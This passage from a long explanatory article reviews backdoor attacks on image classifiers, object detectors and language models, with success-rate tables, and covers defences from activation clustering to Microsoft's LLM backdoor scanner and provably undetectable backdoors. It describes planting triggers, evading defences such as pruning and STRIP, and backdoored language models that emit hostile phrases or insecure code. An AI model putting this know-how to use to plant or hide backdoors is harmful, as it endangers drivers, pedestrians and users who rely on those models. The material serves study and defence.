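They also tested an attacker who could contribute photographs of only 10 of the 75 people in the dataset, with a quarter of those photographs poisoned. Sunglasses still worked every time, and both tattoos and the bandana worked at least 97% of the time, but the white tape's success rate fell to 68%.

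The researchers also digitally added sunglasses and bandanas to pictures of clean faces, trained networks on the edited pictures, and tested them on people wearing the real objects. The real objects worked about as well as the digital ones as triggers. For classifiers, a digital trigger can therefore stand in for a physical one during training, as Gu and colleagues' single Post-it photograph had suggested. But in these portraits the face fills much of the picture, and the trigger is large and close. A small test using a yellow smiley sticker as the trigger on nine kinds of object also passed 90% once the poisoning rate reached 10%, but it also used a classifier.

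### Filming signs from a moving car

For *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) mounted a phone on a car's dashboard and filmed roadside signs in high resolution at 30 to 80 km/h. They filmed each approach from 60 m away down to 10 m, which takes about 2.3 seconds at the top speed and 6 at the lowest. As triggers, they used a flower sticker and Post-it notes, which they stuck at the top or bottom of the signs and, in some videos, beside them. For a second task, they put stickers on top of cars and filmed them in traffic from a drone 20 m up. The collection has 44 videos and more than 32,000 frames, compared with one photograph in BadNets. It covers direct sun and shade, and includes some videos without triggers for comparison.

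Doan and colleagues' main finding goes against the one from faces. Pasting triggers into image files, the usual method, works for classifiers but "does not lead to effective attacks against detectors in the real world". They therefore devised a method called MORPHING, in which the attacker collects pictures of objects that carry the trigger, divides each training scene into a grid, and inserts the objects into empty cells. They describe the results as remarkably successful and report that the method also works when the poisoned examples have correct labels.

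In demonstration videos, a trigger makes the detector read stop, give-way, T-junction and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs, and cars as motorcycles. Further videos in *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset* show the detector no longer reporting some signs, including stop signs. The videos show that a backdoor can work from a moving viewpoint, but they don't show how often it works, because they are a selection of successful clips.

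*BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for several attacks on Doan's filmed signs, including MORPHING and BadDet. BadDet is a plain poisoning attack, much like the original, that pastes a blue square onto a sign and changes the sign's label. In the table, "pasted" means a test on image files and "filmed" means a test on the real signs. Every figure is the share of triggered signs on which the detector reported the attacker's class.

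| Detector | Plain poisoning, pasted | Plain poisoning, filmed | MORPHING, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.3% | 79.8% | 76.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7% | 94.1% | 75.7% |
| DINO | 94.1% | 79.8% | 42.1% |
| YOLOv5 | 96.6% | 82.1% | 73.7% |

When the test moved from image files to real signs, the plain attack's success rate fell by about 14 points on three detectors and hardly at all on Faster R-CNN. That is a real drop, but an attack with an 80% success rate is still effective, and the plain attack beat MORPHING on all four detectors. These results are hard to reconcile with what Doan's group found.

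Some of the disagreement may come from the set-up. Dunnett and colleagues sorted the signs into broad groups, which makes it easier to get a detector to predict the class the attacker wants. They scaled each pasted trigger to a tenth of the sign's shorter side, and an attack trained at one fixed size would probably have done worse. They were also comparing both methods with a new attack of their own, and a method often does worse when a rival team tests it than when its inventors do.

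### When the detector reports both signs

Much depends on what counts as success. A detector can draw several boxes around one object and give each a different label, so it can report a 110 km/h sign and a stop sign in the same place. The usual attack success rate counts that as a win for the attacker. Dunnett and colleagues therefore also measured how often the detector still found the true sign when the trigger was present. For plain poisoning on the filmed signs, the results were:

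| Detector | Attacker's sign reported | True sign still reported |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| DINO | 79.8% | 22.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 82.1% | 21.8% |

Faster R-CNN almost always reported the true sign along with the false one, even though the attack on it looks the strongest by the usual measure. It had learned from the poisoned data to add a false reading but not to drop the correct one. On DINO and YOLOv5, the false reading usually replaced the true one.

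Gu and colleagues' detector was also a Faster R-CNN. It confidently labeled the sign in their Post-it photograph as a speed limit, but that label alone doesn't rule out a second box labeled "stop". A car that received both labels could still stop.

This lenient way of counting doesn't help attacks that try to make a sign disappear, since they succeed only if the detector no longer reports the real sign. In the simplest version, the attacker deletes the bounding boxes of triggered signs in the training images.

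| Detector | Plain deletion, pasted | Plain deletion, filmed | MORPHING, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59.0% | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.2% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| DINO | 94.4% | 70.3% | 54.9% |
| YOLOv5 | 65.1% | 35.5% | 50.7% |

Here the results are closer to those of Doan's group. Plain poisoning was much less effective on the road than in image files, and on two detectors it had little effect left. MORPHING worked better than plain poisoning on three of the four detectors, though only slightly on FCOS.

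An attacker who controls training can do better than one who only poisons the data. Dunnett and colleagues added a penalty to the loss that grows when the detector is confident of a triggered object's true class. With Faster R-CNN, this kept detection of the attacker's sign at 89.8% on the filmed footage and cut detection of the true sign from 99.0% to 26.8%. It also raised the disappearance rate on that detector from 0.5% to 62.0%. On YOLOv5, however, plain poisoning worked better for relabeling a sign. *Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) attacks the final step in which many detectors discard overlapping boxes. Its trigger is an interaction between real objects instead of a pattern on one of them.

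### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) used a much larger trigger in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* and found the same difference between detectors. Their trigger is a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, bought online for about $3.50, and the backdoor hides anyone who wears it from the detector. They filmed volunteers, drew boxes around everyone except the wearer of the blue shirt, and added about 550 of these images to a standard training set, a poisoning rate of around 3%. Some of the images also showed people in black or yellow shirts with the same bear, correctly boxed, so that the network would respond only to the bear on a blue shirt.

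The researchers then ran three one-stage detectors, which find and label objects in a single pass, on videos of different people wearing the shirt. Outdoors, at a car-park entrance and on a crowded basketball court, the shirt hid its wearer in at least 98% of frames on average. Indoors, in worse light, the average for one detector fell to 90.5%. When the wearer walked away from the camera, hiding the bear from view, the detectors found him almost every time.

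Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, was harder to fool. Poisoned data alone did not hide the wearer satisfactorily, but when the attacker could also change the loss function, average success rose to as much as 94% with the same poisoned images. Faster R-CNN was also hard to fool on road signs, where plain deletion almost never worked. The misleading 94% success rate in the BadDet result came from an attack that could succeed even if the detector still found the true object.

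The T-shirt attack worked with poisoned data alone on detectors that Doan's group might have expected to resist it. But its poisoned images were real photographs, and a shirt is far bigger than a Post-it note. Everyone in the main set of videos was within about 10 m of the camera. The researchers found that distance and light mattered most, because both affect how clearly the trigger shows up on camera. They ran the detectors on phone videos rather than in a car.

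Other teams have tried different cameras and objects. *Physical Backdoor* (Yin et al., 2024) used temperature as the trigger for detectors that work with thermal cameras, and reached a success rate of up to 98.38% at a traffic intersection and in a parking lot. *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks meant to overload or blind a detector, and their triggers can be natural objects such as a basketball.

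### Hiding a trigger that the camera has to see

A trigger on a real road must be bold enough for a camera to pick up, which also makes it easy for people to notice. Anyone who finds the trigger in the training data also knows what to look for on the street. *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection* (2024) proposes to avoid this by using one trigger to plant the backdoor and a different one to activate it. Chen and colleagues had earlier used faint sunglasses in training and dark ones in the attack, but those were two strengths of the same trigger.

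Two more recent attacks use fluorescent ink, which is transparent until someone shines ultraviolet light on it. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied graffiti on real signs and chose a red heart in the upper half of the sign. Under their sizing rule, the heart is 10 cm wide on a 60 cm sign, slightly larger than a Post-it note. To prepare the backdoor, they photographed the glowing ink in different light and at different distances, used software to generate intermediate versions, and pasted the results onto signs in the training images. In this scenario, the attacker controls the whole training process.

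The main test used 104 iPhone photographs of real signs, with the camera and a 120-watt lamp both 5 m away. The attacks were meant to hide signs, make blank panels look like signs, or cause signs to be misread, and were tested on two detectors and two models that answer questions about pictures. Success ranged from 94.23% (98 of 104 photographs) to 100%. All the photographs were taken at the same distance and light level, roughly that of an overcast day, so the test shows that the attack is reliable under those conditions but doesn't show whether it would stay reliable as a vehicle approaches a sign. In a separate test, success fell sharply when the camera was more than 20 m away.

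In *FRBAT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker, who can only poison the data. They used ink that glows green and trained the networks on patches of random shape, so the ink on the real sign need not match a fixed pattern. For the physical test, they put a sign on a tripod on a closed road and lit it by hand. At 1 and 2 m, the attack worked at least 90% of the time, by day and by night. In daylight, the glow was too faint to see clearly at 3 m. At night, success at 4 m dropped to 50% from the worst angle. The rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts at each position.

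These distances are short, since a car at 30 km/h covers 4 m in half a second. The networks were also classifiers, so they did not have to find the sign first. Yuan and colleagues did include detectors, but ran them on photographs uploaded to a workstation, so neither team tested a car's own system.

*FRBAT* also compares its ink with older attacks on image files, and the success of BadNets, the original method, depended on the dataset. At a poisoning rate of 5%, BadNets succeeded 90.7% of the time on German signs, 87.8% on Chinese signs and 71.3% on Belgian signs, averaged over four networks. On one network, the Belgian figure was 53.5%. The ink succeeded about 97% of the time on all three datasets at that rate, but at 1% its success rate fell to 8.8% on Belgian signs, compared with 91.1% on German ones. The German dataset is much larger, so 1% of it means many more poisoned images, and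 the gap is consistent with the number of poisoned images mattering more than their share.

### Do defences notice real objects?

Most defences against backdoors were designed for digital triggers, and Wenger and colleagues tested four of them on their face-recognition networks. Neural Cleanse looks for a small change to the input that would make a finished model assign any image to the same class. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering compare the network's internal responses to training examples to find the poisoned ones. STRIP blends each incoming picture with others and checks whether the label stays unusually constant. The first column gives the share of backdoored models that the defence flagged, and the other columns give the share of poisoned or triggered photographs that it caught.

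| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Catching about 40% of the poisoned photographs did little to stop the attack. When the researchers removed everything Spectral Signatures had flagged and retrained the network, the attack success rate fell by less than 2%. Even if the defence had removed only poisoned photographs, the poisoning rate would still have been about 16%, and the researchers had found that 15% to 25% was enough for most triggers. Activation Clustering wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of clean photographs, so on those figures it was at least as likely to flag a clean photograph as a poisoned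 one.

Wenger's group blames the defences' shared assumption that a trigger causes unusual behaviour inside the network. A square of random pixels may do that, but sunglasses and bandanas are ordinary things that a network may already have learned to represent. The neurons that responded to them overlapped considerably with those that responded to clean faces. STRIP had a simpler problem, which was that blending two photographs made real objects hard to see.

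The road-sign studies report similar failures, with some exceptions. STRIP lowered the fluorescent heart's success rate by less than three points on average. Doan and colleagues concluded that the defences they tried were poorly suited to protecting detectors. When Dunnett and colleagues retrained their backdoored detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, the disappearance attack still worked on more than 40% of triggered signs in most cases.

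Wu and colleagues had more varied results on image files. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor on all three datasets, and ordinary retraining on clean images left the attack's success rate above 85%. A modified form of retraining called FT-SAM cut the rate from 94.5% to 0.5% on German signs but only from 95.3% to 93.9% on Belgian signs, so testing it on German signs alone would have made it look more reliable than it is.

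### From a misread sign to a dangerous car

All the success rates so far are for single images or frames, but a car sees a sign many times as it approaches. Suppose the car accepts a reading only if at least six frames out of ten agree, and each frame is an independent attempt. An attack that works on 80% of frames would then fool the car 97% of the time, while one that works on 42%, as MORPHING did with DINO, would fool it only 20% of the time. Combining frames therefore makes a strong attack more likely to succeed and a weak one less likely. The effect would be smaller in practice, because glare or an awkward angle tends to spoil several frames in a row.

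The order of the frames matters too. A sign is much bigger than the sticker on it, so a car can often read the sign before it can detect the trigger. At 60 m, the camera in the first table would show a sign 25 pixels wide and a note only 2 pixels wide. The attack may fail if the car keeps its first confident reading, but is more likely to succeed if the car gives more weight to the latest and closest view.

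Yuan and colleagues argue that the drop in success beyond 20 m does not reduce the danger, because a car decides what to do only once it is close enough to recognise the sign. This argument is more convincing for speed limit signs than for stop signs. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 32 m to stop gently, slowing by 3 metres per second every second. It should therefore have recognised the stop sign and begun to brake before it reaches the range in which the ink works well, so the attack would have to make it abandon a stop it had already begun. A car that recognised signs only at close range would be more exposed, but it would also drive poorly without an attack.

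A car can check its camera's readings against a map. If the map records a stop sign at a junction, or a limit of 50 km/h on a city street, the car has reason to doubt a camera reading of 110. But maps go out of date and roadworks bring temporary signs, so a designer can't simply make the car follow the map whenever the two disagree. A false reading close to the expected one, such as 80 in place of 60, would also be much harder to reject than 110 in the middle of a town.

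Other sensors help less with signs than with people. Radar can't read what is printed on a metal plate, so a car that relies on cameras to read signs has no independent reading to check the camera's against. Radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) can still detect a pedestrian in a blue T-shirt whom the camera's detector has missed. Ma and colleagues list an earlier attack that makes objects disappear from a lidar detector, so a second sensor doesn't guarantee detection. But an attacker would have to poison two models and put both triggers in the same place to defeat both sensors.

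Yuan and colleagues note that Tesla, Nissan and Honda fit sign recognition to their cars. Testing a backdoor on one of those systems is difficult because the researcher would have to poison the manufacturer's training data or replace the model in the car. Testing an adversarial sticker is much easier because it requires no such access.

An early dispute about adversarial stickers shows that such tests can mislead. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that Lu and colleagues argued that adversarial examples were not a concern for detectors in self-driving cars, because distance and angle change as the car moves. The stickers from Eykholt's group seemed to refute this, but the group had computed them to fool a classifier. They fooled neither of the two detectors that Lu's group tried, Faster R-CNN and one other.

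That failure does not apply to backdoors, because a backdoored model has learned its trigger in training. Test results about the later stages of the system still apply. A car that keeps its first reading of a sign, or checks the reading against a map, will do so whether an adversarial sticker or a backdoor caused the error.

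## Can a backdoor be found or removed?

Defenders can find or weaken many backdoors, including the one in the BadNets sign detector. But every practical method relies on an assumption about the trigger, and attackers who know the assumption have usually found a way around it. The choice of method depends on what the defender has access to. A developer who trains her own model can search the training data for poison, a user who downloads a finished model can examine it, and an operator can check each input as it arrives. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors escape every efficient test, but their proof doesn't cover backdoors planted through poisoned data.

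### Searching the training data

A backdoored network gives the same answer for a real speed-limit sign and a stickered stop sign, but for different reasons. As *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) explains, the network recognises the real sign by its own features, and the poisoned one by the features of a stop sign together with the trigger. The difference shows up in the last hidden layer, from which the network computes the label. Activation clustering looks for it in five steps:

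1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training image through it and record the activations, meaning the outputs of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the activations by label and compress each set to a few dimensions.
4. Split each set in two with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres and assigns each point to the nearer one.
5. Decide whether the two clusters are honest and poisoned images, or just an arbitrary division of honest ones.

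The last step is the hard one, because k-means returns two clusters even when the data are clean. A defender can measure how well separated the clusters are, but *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that many clean sets scored as high as sets containing triggered images. That study used triggers discovered in honestly trained models. Planted triggers can also be too subtle for the method. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), a single-pixel trigger in CIFAR-10 leaves poisoned and clean images too close together to separate.

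A related method, spectral signatures, gives each image a score. Let $R(x_i)$ be the activations for image $x_i$, let $\hat{R}$ be their average over all images with the same label, and let $v$ be the direction in which the activations vary most around that average. The score is

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network.

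The worked example with octagons and stickers shows why this can succeed. The signs labelled "speed limit" are 1,000 clean ones with $(o, s) = (0, 0)$ and 50 poisoned ones with $(1, 1)$. If $o$ and $s$ serve as the activations, all the variation lies along the line between these two points. Each poisoned sign scores 1.81 and each clean one 0.0045, a ratio of 400 to 1. In experiments on real networks, *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) reports that the method removed many and often all of the poisoned images. After retraining, the error rate on triggered images was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

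The method assumes that poisoned images stand out from the rest of their class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) breaks this assumption with poisoned images that have correct-looking labels, show no visible trigger and produce activations much like those of clean images. The researchers made the test easy by specifying which class contained the poison and letting the defence flag 135 images, although only 100 were poisoned. The defence caught no poisoned images for most of the class pairs they tried, and almost half in its best case. Backdoors triggered by real objects such as sunglasses also got past both methods in the face-recognition experiments.

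### Searching a finished model for its trigger

A user who downloads a model without its training data can still search for the trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues reasoned in *Neural Cleanse* that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Making a clean network classify every image as a speed-limit sign would require covering much of each image, but a small patch is enough if the network has a backdoor. The defender therefore looks for the smallest patch that makes the network assign every input to a given class, and repeats the search for each class.

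A patch consists of a mask $m$, which gives every pixel a value from 0 (leave it alone) to 1 (replace it), and a pattern $\Delta$ of replacement colours. For a suspected target class $y_t$ and a set of clean images $X$, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \sum_{x \in X} \mathcal{L}\Big(f\big((1-m)\odot x + m \odot \Delta\big),\, y_t\Big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term is small when the patched images get the label $y_t$. The second is the total size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily size counts. This is the kind of calculation that finds adversarial stickers, except that one patch has to work on every image.

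The defender then checks whether any class has a suspiciously small patch. Suppose a digit classifier yields patches of size 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 74, 78, 80 and 85 for nine digits and 12 for the tenth. The median size is 71, and the median distance from it is 7. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives a unit of 10.4. The patch of size 12 is 59 below the median, or $59/10.4 = 5.7$ units. The method flags any patch more than 2 units below the median, and none of the others comes near that limit.

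Once the defender has a patch, she can remove the backdoor by pasting the patch onto clean images, keeping their correct labels, and retraining the model on them. These images have the same effect as the correctly labeled stop signs with stickers in the worked example, which pushed the sticker weight back down.

The outlier test needs a reasonable number of classes. The BadNets sign detector had only three. With three patch sizes, the unit depends only on the smaller of the two gaps around the median. A network with no backdoor and patches of size 60, 70 and 72 would raise a false alarm, because 60 is 3.4 units below the median.

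The search also relies on one patch working on images of every class. In the single-target attack on road signs, the sticker only had to change how the model classified stop signs, and in the all-to-all attack on digits, the trigger made the model assign each digit to a different class. A defender could search every pair of source and target classes separately, but a model with 43 kinds of sign would need 1,806 searches instead of 43.

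The most basic assumption of these methods is that the trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that they miss backdoors triggered by a change in the style of the whole image. Such a change alters different pixels in every picture, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce it.

### Checking inputs as they arrive

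An operator who can't inspect the model can still test each input before acting on the model's output. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) does this by exploiting the strength of the trigger. When a photograph of a stop sign is blended with a photograph of something else, a clean network's prediction becomes uncertain, but a backdoored network still confidently predicts the target class if the blend contains its trigger.

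The operator makes $N$ copies of the incoming image, blends each with a different clean image, and runs them all through the model. If $p_{n,c}$ is the probability that the model gives class $c$ for copy $n$, the average entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{c} p_{n,c} \log_2 p_{n,c}$$

Entropy measures the model's uncertainty, from zero when it is certain of one class to about 3.3 when it considers ten classes equally likely. The operator measures $H$ for many clean images in advance, chooses a threshold that few of them fall below, and rejects any later input with $H$ below it. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger or the model's weights. However, rejecting a car's reading of a sign doesn't determine whether the car should stop.

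The method assumes that the trigger survives blending and produces the same answer regardless of the rest of the image. Blending can hide a trigger that is a real object, as the face-recognition tests showed. In the all-to-all attack, the network's answer depends on the digit as well as the trigger, so blending the digit would probably make the output as uncertain as a clean network's.

An attacker who controls training can also train the model to defeat the test. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a model trained so that clean and triggered images have nearly identical entropies. This training lowered the attack success rate only from 99.97% to 95.16% and clean accuracy only from 99.12% to 97.36%.

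### Fine-Pruning on the BadNets sign detector

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues tested a defence against the BadNets road-sign attack. They used their own copy of the random-target BadNet, which had an attack success rate of 99.2% before they applied the defence.

Liu's group first tried pruning, which means deleting neurons. To remove the trigger neurons from the last convolutional layer, they ran clean images through the network, ranked the layer's neurons by average activation, and deleted them one at a time, starting with the least active. The first deletions changed nothing, because those neurons responded to neither signs nor stickers. The next deletions removed neurons that the backdoor used, and the attack began to fail. Later deletions removed neurons that the network needed for ordinary signs.

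A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure only accuracy on clean inputs, so she prunes neurons until that accuracy has fallen as far as she will accept. With the drop limited to 4%, pruning cut the attack success rate to 35%. In the sign detector and two other backdoored networks, for faces and speech, the attack collapsed only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons.

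An attacker who expects the defender to prune the network can prune it before adding the backdoor. Liu and colleagues trained a clean network, deleted its inactive neurons, and trained the smaller network on the poisoned data, so the backdoor had to share neurons with ordinary sign recognition. They then put the deleted neurons back as decoys, adjusted to stay inactive, so that the network again had the design the user had ordered. Only about 3% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were active. The attack success rate started lower, at 90%, but it stayed high under pruning. The defender deleted the decoys first, and further pruning reduced the detector's clean accuracy without removing the backdoor.

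The second defence was fine-tuning on clean images. It barely helped against the original BadNet, because the trigger neurons stay inactive on clean images and so fine-tuning does not change them. It helped a good deal against the pruning-aware attack, because that backdoor used neurons that clean images also activate.

Fine-pruning combines the two methods. The defender prunes the network, then retrains what is left on clean images. The table gives attack success rates, with clean accuracy in brackets where Liu and colleagues report it.

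| Defence | Original BadNet | Pruning-aware BadNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% (85%) | 90% (82%) |
| Pruning alone | 35% | remained high |
| Retraining alone | 92% (86%) | 42% (87%) |
| Pruning and retraining | 29% (87%) | 37% (87%) |

Combining pruning with retraining is the safest choice for a defender who doesn't know which attack she faces. If she only retrains, the original attack can still succeed 92% of the time, while doing both limits either attack to a success rate of at most 37%. She also loses no clean accuracy, since retraining raised it in every case.

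The remaining 29% and 37% overstate the backdoor's remaining effect. The original network, which had no backdoor, scored 8.9% on this measure, so even a perfect defence would probably not bring the figure to zero. Liu and colleagues point out that any wrong answer counts as a success in this attack, whereas the face-recognition attack had one target class, and fine-pruning reduced its success rate to 0%. They didn't test the version of the road-sign attack that makes the network classify stop signs as speed limits.

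The pruning-aware attacker hadn't prepared for pruning followed by fine-tuning, and Liu and colleagues conceded that they couldn't guarantee their defence against an attacker who had. Such an attacker would look for weights from which fine-tuning on clean data settles into a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would erase everything the network had learned, but fine-tuning would then amount to training from scratch, and it is worthwhile only because it is much faster than that. Fine-tuning the speech network took less than an hour, while training a network of that design from scratch can take more than six days.

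### How reliably can defenders flag a bad image model?

Researchers usually score a detection method by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the method gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect method scores 1. *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization* (Hossain and Oates, 2022) compared several methods on digit classifiers. Activation clustering scored 0.66, and Neural Cleanse scored at most 0.82. Hossain and Oates's own method, which feeds statistical features extracted from a model's weights to a second classifier, scored 0.91.

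The test conditions favoured the second classifier, which had been trained on 400 digit models, half of them with exactly the backdoor it later had to find. Its score is therefore weak evidence that it can detect unfamiliar triggers. The backdoor also caused only 0s to be misread as 9s, which violates Neural Cleanse's assumption that one patch works on every class. With 50 test models, the margins of error ran from 0.06 to 0.15.

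For object detectors, they found only one earlier method to compare with theirs. The earlier method scored 0.81 and took about six and a half hours, while theirs scored 0.89 and took 36 minutes.

Later defences have worked better in some settings, but none has been reliable in all of them. FT-SAM, for example, had uneven results on German and Belgian signs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) reported that a backdoor planted by editing the weights of modern image classifiers survived five defences, including Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning, unless the defender damaged the model so badly that it was useless.

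### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Neural Cleanse searches for a patch by making small changes to pixel values. This doesn't work directly on text, because words can't be changed by small amounts, and a five-token trigger from a vocabulary of 32,000 could take more than $10^{22}$ forms. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) narrowed the search by getting the model to output its own training data. Their scanner, which Microsoft announced in February 2026, works in four steps.

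First, the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next word. It then searches the output for recurring strings of characters, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.

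Next, it puts short pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and scores each candidate $x$ over a set of questions $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\big]$$

A low score is suspicious. The Greek letters are weights. The attention term is low when the model gives the candidate little attention while processing the question. This can indicate a trigger because the researchers found that backdoored models process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term is low when the model's predictions of the next words become unusually certain, which is the same sign STRIP uses for images. The divergence term is low when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.

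Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply. The researchers tested it on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two.

| Hidden behaviour | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a fixed hostile phrase | 41 | 36 |
| Writes insecure code | 6 | 5 |
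| None (clean models) | 13 | 0 |

Detecting a backdoor doesn't require finding the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. One of the insecure-code models was detected using a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of security holes. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor.

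The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. In a public collection of thousands of models, if one in a thousand had a backdoor, a false-alarm rate of even 1% would produce about ten false alarms for every real case.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. This is true of the search but less true of the final check, which measured how similar the answers were in the fixed-phrase test and counted security holes in the code test. A backdoor that did something else, such as leaking files, might need a different check.

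Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it can't examine a model available only as an online service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and the researchers have tried it only on text-only models. According to the paper, the work concentrates on fixed triggers, and an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

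The first step may also fail if the trigger is a subject rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from that model was related to the trigger, and even that text would not have activated the backdoor. The test used a single sampling setting and none of the scanner's later steps, so it is stronger evidence against the memorisation premise than against the scanner as a whole.

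### Removing backdoors from language models

A defender who finds the trigger can train the model against it, but several recent methods try to work from the model's internals. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the models' internal activity into separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the behaviour. Switching off certain others suppressed the change of language, and switching some on could produce it without the trigger. A defender who deletes the features that detect the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

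The researchers knew the trigger in advance, which a real defender would not. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender tries to solve this problem by planting a second backdoor and using the internal mechanisms it shares with the unknown one to remove both. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, the defender uses reinforcement learning to train the poisoned model to output its own trigger, then uses that output to build defences.

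Triggers based on meaning remain difficult to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as "the year is 2028" and gave themselves the large advantage of knowing what the backdoor did. They recovered the trigger in simple models made for the purpose, but their methods failed in more realistic ones.

Another approach is to catch the model when it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers, called probes, that detected imminent misbehaviour from a model's internal activity with an AUC above 0.99, without needing the trigger. But an attacker who knew about a probe could train the backdoor to avoid it, and the same probe might not work on another family of models. Standard safety training can't replace these methods, because it has left planted backdoors in place.

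### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Each of these defences led to a better attack, or probably will. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can, in some cases, plant a backdoor that is undetectable. Like Gu and colleagues, they imagined a dishonest trainer. He returns a classifier with two possible answers and keeps a secret key, which lets him flip the answer for any input by making a small change to that input. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size.

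They proved two main results, which differ in how much access the defender has. In the first, the defender can only send inputs to the classifier and see its answers. The attacker uses a digital signature, a code that only someone with a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. He adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats part of every input as a message and the rest as a possible signature, and changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. In a loan application, the signature could sit in the last few digits of the amount requested.

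Someone without the key can't produce a valid signature, so they can't find even one input on which the honest and backdoored classifiers disagree. This method works for any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. However, the signature checker is in the network's weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it from a defender who inspects the weights.

In the second result, the defender sees everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a particular kind of network with one hidden layer, called random Fourier features:

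$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ at random and then trains only the output weights $w_i$. A dishonest trainer draws the $g_i$ from a different distribution, chosen so that each $g_i$'s dot product with a secret vector $\kappa$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $\kappa$ to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since $\cos(\theta + \pi) = -\cos\theta$, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

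To anyone without $\kappa$, the vectors look like ordinary random numbers. An efficient test that could distinguish them from random numbers would also solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be hard and use as a basis for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The attacker only has to tamper with the random numbers, so he can run the correct training program on the correct data. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for another one-layer network, based on the assumption that a different problem is hard.

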